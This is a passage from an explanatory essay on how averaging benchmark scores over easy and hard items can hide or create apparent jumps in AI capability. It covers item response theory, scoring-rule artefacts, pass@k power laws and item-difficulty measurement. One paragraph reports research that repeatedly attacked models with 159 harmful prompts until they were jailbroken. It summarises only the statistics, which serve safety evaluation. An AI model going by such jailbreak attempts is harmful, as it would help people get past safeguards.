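# Difficulty-stratified benchmark analysis: how averaging over easy and hard items can hide or create apparent jumps in AI capability

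## Benchmark averages, items and apparent jumps

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. An item may be a four-option exam question, an arithmetic problem, or a programming problem whose solution a script checks. MMLU, long a standard test for language models, contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from mathematics to law. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 smaller benchmarks. Developers usually report a model's result on such a test as a single number, the share of items it answered correctly.

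That number comes from a table called the response matrix. It has a row for every model and a column for every item, and each cell is 1 if the model answered the item correctly and 0 if it didn't. Here is a small invented example.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Aggregate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Large | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

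Aggregate accuracy is the mean of a row. If Yᵢⱼ is the result of model i on item j, and there are N items, then

accuracy of model i = (Yᵢ₁ + Yᵢ₂ + … + Yᵢₙ) / N

and every item counts equally, however easy or hard it is. The last column alone suggests that nothing happened between Small and Medium and that Large then moved ahead. But Medium gained item 2 and lost item 4. The average registers neither change, and nobody can work back from the average to the matrix. Real matrices are big: Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, worked with 6,612 saved versions of language models and 37,682 questions, and a full table of that size would have about 249 million cells.

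### Emergent abilities and why they worried people

A scaling curve plots performance against training compute, model size or release date. Compute is usually counted in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations used in training. By 2022 researchers knew that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly along such a curve, but scores on particular tasks often did not improve smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases and defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The score stays near the level of random guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above that level.

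The arithmetic example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at about 10²³ FLOPs. On MMLU, models trained with roughly 10²² FLOPs or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did much better.

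An apparent jump is a stretch of a scaling curve that is flat and then rises steeply, whatever the cause. The emergence threshold is the amount of compute at which the rise begins, and it can differ between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models stayed near it, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

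Forecasters test small, cheap models and extrapolate from their scores. When those scores are flat, forecasters may predict that larger models will do no better, and this kind of extrapolation has been wrong before. GPT-3 failed to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Greater scale later proved to be enough, when a PaLM model with 540 billion parameters beat chance without any significant change of architecture.

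Jumps in scores also make safety thresholds harder to use. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards before releasing any model that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking skill. If scores rise gradually, each test gives some notice of the next result, but if they jump, a model can go from chance level to well above the threshold between two tests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Understanding AI from the Inside* about checkpoints, the saved states of a model partway through training. Where a small increase in training can bring a new capability, they write, testing checkpoints gives limited assurance about the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the difficulty of predicting new capabilities, "even for developers", among the recurring gaps in the evidence.

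If the models below the threshold were improving in some relevant way while the score stayed flat, a better analysis of the same answers might have given warning of the jump. If they had learned nothing relevant, no behavioural test could have done so.

### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that much of the suddenness came from the scoring rule. A language model writes its answer token by token, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose it gets each token right with probability p, and suppose the benchmark gives credit only when all L tokens of the answer are right. Then, approximately,

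accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Success per token | Fully correct answers | Expected wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The first and third columns change steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises steeply. Its slope is L × p^(L−1), so raising the success rate per token by one percentage point adds about 1.3 points of accuracy when p is 0.80 and about 6.3 points when p is 0.95.

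Small test sets make the flat part look even flatter. A model with a true accuracy of 0.6% will, more often than not, get every item wrong on a 100-item test and score exactly zero.

The formula assumes that tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is false but keep the formula because its curves resemble the published ones. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive the same expression from a weaker assumption. They define p as the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right. This probability must be the same at every step, but the steps need not be independent.

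Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match accuracy, scores jumped for answers of four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the corrections an answer needs, the improvement was smooth. With larger test sets, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact string match or multiple-choice grade.

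Multiple-choice grade can create apparent jumps even when the answer is a single token. It scores an item 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. A small rise in the correct option's probability, say from 0.30 to 0.36, can move it past a wrong option and change the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, changes only a little. For LaMDA, switching from multiple-choice grade to Brier score removed the jumps.

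Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that earlier claims of emergent abilities in language models might well be artefacts of measurement, not that such abilities are impossible. There is evidence that scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam benchmark, and plotted accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score against training loss instead of compute. All three improved abruptly once the loss fell below a certain point, even though the probability and the Brier score are continuous measures. Barez and colleagues, reviewing this and later work, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

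### A different problem: unequal items

A scoring rule turns the answer to a single item into a number. Averaging then combines these numbers across items, and it can distort a curve even if every item has a continuous score. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, argues that any claim of emergence should pass a separate check for each. The concern here is how averaging affects a curve when the items differ in difficulty. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty to look for an explanation of jumps.

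Zhao and Ren give a small example of how an average can mislead. A model always solves half of the items and never solves the other half, so its mean success rate is 50%. If it gets two attempts at each item, and an item counts as solved when either attempt succeeds, the rate is still 50%. Someone who knew only the mean would calculate 1 − 0.5² = 75%. That calculation would be right if the model had a 50% chance of solving each item, but here its chance is either 0% or 100%.

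The two effects can occur in the same test. At a success rate of 0.90 per token, a one-token answer is right 90% of the time, a five-token answer 59% and a ten-token answer 35%, so under exact match a long answer is one way an item can be hard. Even when the scoring rule is fixed, as with multiple-choice grade, the set of items affects whether the benchmark average jumps. It jumps if many items flip from wrong to right at about the same scale, and rises more gradually if they flip at widely spread scales.

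### Ability and difficulty on one scale

To say how unequal items are, one needs a model of how success depends on both the test-taker and the item. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, supplies it. Each language model gets an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model (1PL),

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

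The chance of success depends only on the difference between ability, θ, and difficulty, b. An item's difficulty is defined as the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success on it. The logarithm of the odds of success is θ − b, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, on every item. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to all abilities and all difficulties leaves every prediction unchanged.

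The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination a for each item, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

The table follows one item of difficulty 1. Its last column adds a guessing level, which the next part explains.

| Ability θ | Rasch | 2PL with a = 2 | Rasch curve with 25% guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 0.2% | 29% |
| −1 | 12% | 2% | 34% |
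| 0 | 27% | 12% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 80% |
| 3 | 88% | 98% | 91% |
| 4 | 95% | 99.8% | 96% |

The Rasch model is easier to fit and interpret, but it assumes that all items have equal discrimination, which is often false. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied IRT to eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination differed roughly tenfold among items within each benchmark. Statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption on all eight.

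Both formulas give a model with a higher θ a higher predicted chance of success on every item, easy or hard. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) calls this "a common ordering". If stronger models really do worse on some items, neither formula can represent that, and the resulting poor fit is itself a finding.

### Floor, ceiling and guessing

In the Rasch column, equal gains in ability add different amounts to the score. The step from −2 to −1 adds 7 percentage points, the step from 0 to 1 adds 23, and the step from 3 to 4 adds 7. Changes in ability barely affect the score near the bottom of its range (the floor) or near the top (the ceiling).

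Truong and colleagues found that estimated ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The score on a single hard item, plotted against that logarithm, will then look flat, climb and level off even though ability rises steadily throughout, so a flat score on a hard item is weak evidence that ability is not changing.

Multiple-choice items have a raised floor. A model that knows nothing still gets about one in four right when there are four options. The three-parameter model (3PL), which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) sets beside the other two, handles this with a guessing level c:

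P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

The usual value of c is one divided by the number of options. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, have between 2 and 19 options, so the guessing level ranges from 50% down to about 5%. A score of 40% is therefore below chance on a two-option task but far above chance on a 19-option task.

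Guessing also narrows the range of scores. With four options, the score can move only between 25% and 100%, and the step from −2 to −1 in the table shrinks from 7 points to 5. On a test of 100 such items, luck typically shifts a guessing model's score by about 4 points, so real progress at the guessing level is easy to miss. The guessing level is an average over many items, so it can't show whether a particular correct answer was luck. Small's success on item 4 in the first table may have been luck, but the matrix still records it as a 1.

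In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, adding the guessing parameter c improved the fit on only one of the eight benchmarks by one of two standard criteria, and on none by the other. But those benchmarks count a safe response as the correct answer, so the result may not carry over to four-option exam questions.

### What a stratified analysis asks

A stratified analysis sorts the items of a benchmark into groups of similar difficulty, or strata, and draws a separate scaling curve for each. It requires the response matrix, or at least each model's score on each stratum. With these in hand, a researcher can ask:

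- Over the flat stretch of the aggregate curve, was each stratum flat too?
- Which strata produced the rise, and did they begin to rise at the same amount of compute?
- Would a different mix of easy and hard items have moved the emergence threshold, or removed the jump?
- Did the hard items gain more than a general rise in ability predicts?
- Could the pattern be a product of the way the items were sorted?
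- Using only models from below the threshold, could anyone have forecast the rise?

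## How the mix of easy and hard items shapes the average curve

Every item in a benchmark has a scaling curve of its own, and the benchmark's curve is the mean of them all. Take a model of ability θ and a test of N items with difficulties b₁ to bₙ. Under the Rasch model the expected score is

S(θ) = [σ(θ − b₁) + σ(θ − b₂) + … + σ(θ − bₙ)] / N

Truong and colleagues build their scaling laws on a sum of this kind. The score depends on θ, which describes the model, and on the item difficulties, which were set by its writers before any model took the test. Two teams can therefore get very different curves from the same models if they use different tests.

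### The slope as a count of nearby items

How fast S rises depends on how fast each item's curve rises. The slope of σ(θ − b) works out as p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success on that item. Averaging over the items gives

S′(θ) = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / N

An item adds most to the slope when p is 50%, which happens when its difficulty equals the model's ability. It adds less as the gap between the two widens.

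| Distance between difficulty and ability | Chance of success if the item is harder / easier | Contribution p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 27% / 73% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 12% / 88% | 0.105 |
| 4 | 2% / 98% | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.002 |

The slope is thus a smoothed count of the items whose difficulty is near the model's ability, θ. An item two units away counts a little under half as much as one exactly at θ, and an item six units away counts about a hundredth as much. If a histogram of the difficulties is blurred, its height at θ is the slope of the score there. The blur is about as wide as a single item's curve, so roughly three quarters of an item's total effect on the score falls within two units of its difficulty.

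Discrimination and guessing change how much each item contributes to the average curve's slope. In the 2PL model, an item with discrimination a = 2 contributes twice as much as one with a = 1 when its difficulty matches the AI model's ability, but its contribution shrinks faster as the gap between difficulty and ability grows. On four-option questions, guessing multiplies every item's slope by 0.75.

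The slope of the average curve is the mean of the item curves' slopes, so at any point it can't exceed the slope of the steepest item curve at that point. Under the Rasch model, this limits the slope to at most 25 percentage points per unit of ability for any test, and a benchmark reaches that limit only when all its items are equally difficult. If a score rises faster than the item curves allow, the growth in ability must have sped up, or the items must be steeper than the analyst assumed. By contrast, a suitable mix of items can produce a flat stretch at almost any point on the average curve.

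### Three benchmarks and one rate of progress

Suppose a series of models gains ability in equal steps and takes three tests. The narrow test has only items of difficulty 0. The wide test has equal numbers of items at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The two-peaked test has half its items at −4 and half at 4.

| Ability θ | Narrow | Wide | Two-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 3% | 6% |
| −4 | 2% | 13% | 25% |
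| −2 | 12% | 30% | 44% |
| −1 | 27% | 40% | 48% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 70% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 97% | 94% |

As ability goes from −2 to 2, the score rises by 76 points on the narrow test, 40 on the wide test and 12 on the two-peaked test. At ability 0, the slopes of the three curves are about 25, 10 and 1.8 points per unit of ability. The tests have the same average difficulty, and a model of ability 0 scores 50% on each, so neither figure shows that the curves differ.

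The narrow curve looks most like the published examples of emergence, with scores near zero, a steep climb and then a ceiling. The two-peaked curve has a plateau between two steep rises because of the gap in item difficulty between −4 and 4. A researcher whose weakest model has ability −1 would miss the lower rise and see scores of 48%, 50% and 52% followed by a climb to 94%. The two-peaked score gains 2 points between abilities 0 and 1 and almost 12 between 3 and 4, although ability increases by the same amount each time. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) adds that the score may not move at all when a model improves only within a gap in difficulty.

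The mix can also change how much compute a model needs before a jump appears. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of ability. If the items in the narrow test had difficulty 2 instead of 0, the same curve would appear two units of ability later, and the emergence threshold would be 100 times higher. A threshold in FLOPs therefore depends on both the model family and the test.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It fits one S-shaped curve to each of 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and the paper describes the slope as controlling "the spread in difficulty of the tasks". In the example above, an S-curve with slope 1 fits the narrow test exactly, and a slope of about 0.4 fits the middle of the wide test well. No slope fits the two-peaked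 test, because a single S-curve has no plateau in the middle. The fitted curves predict scores fairly well for most benchmarks with plenty of data, which suggests that wide plateaus of this kind are not typical.

A flat stretch also makes the score a poor guide to ability. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* treats each score as a measurement of capability with an error bar, whose size depends on where the model sits on the benchmark's curve. Dividing the error in the score by the curve's slope gives the error in ability. At θ = 0, an error of 3 percentage points corresponds to 0.12 units of ability on the narrow test, 0.3 on the wide test and 1.7 on the two-peaked test. The problem is even worse at the far ends of a curve. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much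 more capable than GPT.

### A precedent from children's vocabulary

Developmental psychologists encountered this effect before AI researchers did. Toddlers learn words slowly at first, then much faster in their second year, which researchers call a vocabulary explosion. McMurray (2007), in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion*, showed that this can occur without a new mental ability, such as the insight that things have names, although many researchers had explained it that way.

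His simulation had 10,000 words. Every word gained one point at each time step, and the simulated child learned a word when the word's points reached its threshold. The thresholds followed a bell curve, with few easy words and many of medium difficulty. The child learned 1,481 words in the first 2,600 steps and 3,966 in the next 600. The pace of learning rose more than elevenfold, even though every word still gained one point per step.

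The number of words learned in any period is the area under the bell curve over that period, which is the unsmoothed version of the count above. Growth speeds up wherever there are more words at the next level of difficulty than at the current one. McMurray also ran some versions in which each learned word made the remaining words easier to learn, and others in which it made them harder. Vocabulary growth accelerated in both cases, so the acceleration was weak evidence that early words help with learning later ones.

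By the same reasoning, the score on a benchmark with few easy items and many moderately hard ones will accelerate as models improve steadily, then slow once they can solve most of the items.

### How a total can dilute a jump

So far every item has followed the same rising curve, displaced left or right. When groups of items behave differently, the change in the total is the weighted sum of the changes in the groups:

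change in S = w₁ × (change in group 1) + w₂ × (change in group 2) + …

where each weight w is the group's share of the items. Consider a benchmark of 500 items, of which 50 are hard. Between one model and the next, accuracy on the hard items goes from 5% to 65%, and accuracy on the others stays at 90%.

| Group | Items | Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier items | 450 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
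| Hard items | 50 | 5% | 65% | +60 points |
| All items | 500 | 81.5% | 87.5% | +6 points |

The hard items make up 10% of the benchmark, so a 60-point gain on them raises the total by 6 points. If they made up 1%, the total would rise by 0.6 points, which most readers would attribute to noise. If the 50 hard items were a separate test, the same answers would produce a 60-point jump in the headline score. Nobody could tell from the total alone whether accuracy rose by 60 points on only the hard items or by 6 points on every group of items.

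A safety threshold of 90% on the total score would miss the change, because the later model still scores below 90% even though it now solves most of the problems that the earlier model nearly always failed.

Under the Rasch model, the hard items' rise from 5% to 65% requires about 3.6 more units of ability. A general gain of that size would also have taken the easier items from 90% to above 99%, but they didn't move, which the total score doesn't show. Either the improvement was specific to the hard items, or something kept scores on the easier ones down. Ho and colleagues mention one possible cause, errors in the benchmark, which can keep scores below 100% however good the model is.

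### Opposite trends that cancel

Dilution shrinks a change in the average score, and cancellation can remove it. The next example uses a benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard items and a series of increasingly large models.

| Model | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 66% | 34% | 50% |
| 3 | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| 4 | 78% | 22% | 50% |
| 5 | 84% | 36% | 60% |
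| 6 | 90% | 60% | 75% |

The average in the last column is flat for four models and then climbs by 25 points over the next two, which looks like an emergent ability with a threshold just after model 4. Accuracy on the easy items rose by 6 points at every step, while accuracy on the hard items fell until model 4 and then recovered. The average stayed flat while these changes offset each other, and the apparent jump began when accuracy on the hard items started to recover. Because the easy items improved steadily, they don't explain the timing of the jump. To explain it, we need to know why larger models were getting worse on hard items and why they stopped.

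Gains in one group can cancel losses in the other even when the groups differ in size. The overall average stays flat whenever one group's weight times its gain equals the other group's weight times its loss. For example, 400 easy items that gain 2 points each offset 100 hard items that lose 8 points each.

Neither the Rasch model nor the 2PL model allows a decline like the one in the hard column, so it needs another explanation. On multiple-choice questions, for instance, a better model may favor a tempting wrong option that a weaker model chooses no more often than the other options. Accuracy can then fall below the guessing level, as it does here for model 4 if the questions have four options. Wu and Lo found such opposing trends in real benchmark data.

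### Averages with a shape that no item has

A benchmark's average curve may not show how models learn a typical item, though people tend to read it that way. In the two-peaked test above, the average has a plateau halfway up, but no single item's curve does. In the wide test, the average climbs at 10 points per unit of ability, while each item's curve climbs at 25 when the models' ability matches the item's difficulty.

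If 100 items each go straight from always wrong to always right, each at a different one of 100 evenly spaced amounts of compute, the average rises one percentage point at a time. The curve looks like a straight line even though each item jumps, so a smooth benchmark curve is not evidence that the underlying skills develop smoothly.

In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) studied a common way of improving answers, in which a model writes k answers to a question, a separate program called a verifier scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. They plotted accuracy against k for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions. The benchmark average rose smoothly, while the curves for individual questions were spread from 0 to 1.

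They also split the variance in whether a selected answer is correct into a part within questions, because the same question can go well or badly on different tries, and a part between questions, because some questions are harder than others. Across 185 sets of scored answers, with 64 answers per question, about three quarters of the variance was between questions. If average accuracy is 50%, the total variance is 0.25 and three quarters of it is about 0.19, which gives a standard deviation between questions of 0.43. Accuracy on a question is therefore typically about 43 points from the average, near 0% or 100%, and hardly any questions are near 50%.

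### Repeated attempts: how exponentials add up to a power law

The best-understood case of an average curve that differs in form from the curves of individual problems also comes from repeated attempts. In many coding and mathematics tests, a model tries each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Researchers call the share of problems solved pass@k. The horizontal axis is the number of attempts instead of training compute, but the averaging works the same way.

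Let pᵢ be the chance of solving problem i in one attempt. If attempts are independent, then

chance that all k attempts fail = (1 − pᵢ)^k

This is exponential decay, in which each additional attempt multiplies the failure rate by the same factor. Researchers had found that averages over whole benchmarks instead followed a power law, k^(−b), in which each doubling of the attempts cuts the failure rate by a fixed factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out to explain how both could be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

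The answer lies in the mix of success rates. Suppose they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

The table compares this with a benchmark where every problem has a 50% success rate, and with one where success rates are spread evenly between 10% and 100%.

| Attempts k | Failure rate, all problems at 50% | Failure rate, 0% to 100% | Failure rate, 10% to 100% |
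|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2.2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 32 |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 101 | 1 in 3.8 million |

In each benchmark, every problem's failure rate falls exponentially. The middle column falls slowly because the easy problems are soon solved, leaving the hard ones. After k attempts, the model has probably solved any given problem with p well above 1/k, and probably not one with p well below it. If p is spread evenly, the share of problems with p below 1/k is 1/k, which is close to the integral's result. The model has a 50% chance of solving a randomly chosen problem on the first attempt, but for problems still unsolved after ten attempts, its average chance on the next is 1/12, or about 8%.

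As the last column shows, removing the hardest tenth of the benchmark, the problems with success rates below 10%, lowers the failure rate after 100 attempts from about 1% to less than one in a million and turns the power law back into an exponential.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The converse also holds under mild regularity conditions. Strictly, the theorem concerns the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which almost equals the average failure rate once failures are rare. An even spread of success rates is the case b = 1. A smaller b means that more problems have success rates near zero and that progress is slower.

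They checked this on data from the Pythia family of open language models, which had attempted 128 mathematics problems many times, and on attempts to jailbreak several commercial and open models with 159 harmful prompts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. On each problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The distributions of success rates had the required tails, except for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Every prompt jailbroke that model within the allowed number of attempts, so its distribution had no tail of very resistant prompts, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

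Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why benchmarks have such tails, neither of which they test. Benchmark authors may deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and researchers may pay more attention to results that show a neat pattern. In either case, the law would come at least partly from the choice of items or of published results.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, reach the same law with a shorter derivation and draw a practical consequence. Language models usually have exponents below 1, which makes the average number of attempts needed per problem infinite, because a few nearly impossible problems dominate the mean. A planner who knew only this average couldn't tell that the typical problem takes few attempts. A system that works on each problem until it solves it has diminishing returns. For example, if b = 0.5, four times as many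 attempts solve only twice as many problems. Moving to a different problem after each failure, and returning to the failures later, solves more problems for any given budget.

### What the average curve leaves open

A score alone doesn't show whether a model is good or the test is easy. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) gives the example of a system with an ability of 2 that takes only items of difficulty 1, and another with an ability of −0.5 that takes items of difficulty −1.5. Both have an expected score of 73%, but on any item they shared, the stronger system's odds of success would be 12 times as high.

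Giving every model the same items removes that problem, but the curve remains ambiguous. It may steepen because ability improved faster or because the models reached many items of similar difficulty. It may flatten because progress stalled, because there is a gap in item difficulty, or because two groups moved in opposite directions. *CurveShift* (2026) points out that the same aggregate trend can come from a general rise in ability or from extra gains on hard tasks.

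The average is also a poor basis for extrapolation. In Zhao and Ren's example, the first-attempt success rate is 50%, but either 25% or 50% of the problems could remain unsolved after a second attempt, depending on the mix of easy and hard problems. If the problems' success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 33% would remain unsolved. All three mixes fit the first-attempt result equally well, and adding more problems to the test wouldn't help distinguish them.

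Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this. With n attempts per problem, even a full tally of how many problems had zero successes, one success and so on generally does not determine the average beyond n attempts. They construct a mix with a finite number of different success rates that gives exactly the same tallies at 64 attempts as the even spread does. Beyond 64 attempts, the failure rate after k attempts is still 1/(k + 1) for the even spread, but eventually falls exponentially for the other mix.

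The ambiguity can be large on real problems. Singh and Singh took public records of 10,000 attempts per problem, worked out what an evaluation with only 16 attempts would have shown, and computed the range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts consistent with that result. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, the top of the range was about 2,600 times the bottom. In the most favourable of their four cases, the factor was 1.5. Forecasters can narrow the range by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates, but the forecast then depends on that assumption.

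The vocabulary explosion shows how much item-level data can change a conclusion. McMurray had established that steady learning was enough to produce the curve. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, asked whether children's learning really is steady. Total vocabulary can't settle this, because a sum of learned words doesn't reveal how difficult each word is. Frank instead used repeated word-by-word reports from the parents of 1,841 children and fitted a Rasch model in which

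ability = κ × log(age) + a constant for each child

If κ is 1, each new hour of speech adds as much to learning as the last, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds that the child says a given word. If κ is 10, doubling the age multiplies those odds by about a thousand. Estimates of κ from five datasets in three languages ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A model with κ fixed at 1 predicted that children would learn many of their early words only in adolescence.

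Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children and estimated the same quantity from their learning curves for single words, getting a value of around 1. The evidence for children depends on parents' reports and on how well the statistical model fits, and it doesn't identify what causes the acceleration. But it does show that the children's learning sped up and the language models' did not, which a curve of total vocabulary could not have established.

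## Measuring how difficult each item is

A researcher who wants to split a benchmark by difficulty first needs a difficulty rating for each item. The rating can come from a source outside the models' results, the share of models that fail the item, a fitted item response theory (IRT) model, or the item's pass rates across models of different sizes. The choice of measure can change which difficulty group an item falls into.

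### Labels from outside the models' results

An external difficulty label rates an item without using the results of the models under study. The evaluator METR times skilled people on its tasks, and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench takes its labels from contest websites. Other benchmarks use the school grade of a question or the number of reasoning steps in its solution. These labels stay the same when new models arrive, and completion times also mean something to people who have never seen the benchmark. The weakness of external labels is that the items that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

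In *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), Ding, Deng and colleagues gave every problem in six datasets a numerical difficulty. For three of the datasets, they based it on human results. For school mathematics contests, they fitted IRT models to the published share of students who solved each problem. For programming problems from Codeforces and chess puzzles from Lichess, they used Glicko-2, a rating system that allows for players who improve over time. Each attempt counts as a game between the person and the problem, so a problem's rating goes up when a strong player fails to solve it.

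The method also gives each difficulty an uncertainty, which can be large. One Lichess puzzle, rated harder than 89% of the set, has a difficulty of 0.418 ± 0.194. Another, rated harder than 71% of the set, has a difficulty of 0.299 ± 0.031. The gap between them is smaller than the first puzzle's uncertainty, so it isn't clear which is harder.

The other three datasets are GSM8K (grade-school word problems), ARC (science questions) and Winogrande (commonsense reasoning). Ding and colleagues estimated the difficulty of their items by fitting IRT to the answers of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. These difficulty labels are external only in a study of models that weren't on the leaderboard.

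### When labels and results disagree

Human difficulty labels sometimes match the models' results fairly well. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared fitted item difficulties on MATH-500 with human-assigned levels from 1 to 5. The median fitted difficulty generally rose with the level, though level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra were exceptions. Fitted difficulties also varied more within the higher levels.

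Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker links between human-based measures and Rasch difficulty. They estimated Rasch difficulties for six benchmarks, using the answers of more than 4,000 models on each, and calculated rank correlations with the human-based measures. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the items in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation for number of solution steps was 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes. The correlation for answer length was 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A measure that tracks Rasch difficulty on one benchmark may therefore not track it on another.

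*RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between human ratings and IRT difficulty, using 35 models and 2,000 mathematics questions. This is compatible with medians that rise from level to level, because many individual items can still be far from their level's median.

Difficulty labels failed to predict model accuracy on a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, labelled 160 questions easy, 182 medium and 64 hard by the number of reasoning steps they required. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only 3 of 12 models. If the labels were meaningless, each model would have a one-in-six chance of producing that order, so about 2 of the 12 would do so by luck. Averaged over the 12 models, accuracy was 80.1% on easy questions, 80.2% on medium and 80.1% on hard.

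LLaMA-3.3-70B scored higher on the hard items (90.6%) than on the easy ones (79.4%). Pall suggests that hard questions usually state their cues explicitly, while medium ones often depend on a single qualifying clause. The items did vary in difficulty, since all 12 models solved the same 143 items and no model solved another 5. But anyone who split the benchmark by its labels would get three curves at about the same height and might conclude that the items were equally difficult.

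### Failure rate against IRT difficulty

The simplest measure based on results is the failure rate, the share of models that got an item wrong. It requires no statistical model, and anyone with the response matrix can recompute it. Many researchers prefer IRT, arguing that a failure by a strong model is more informative about an item than a failure by a weak one. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* makes this argument and then fits a Rasch model to the success rates of 12 models on most of its benchmarks.

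The argument doesn't hold for the Rasch model when every model has answered every item. With M models, the maximum-likelihood estimate of item j's difficulty is the value of bⱼ that solves

number of models that solved item j = σ(θ₁ − bⱼ) + σ(θ₂ − bⱼ) + … + σ(θₘ − bⱼ)

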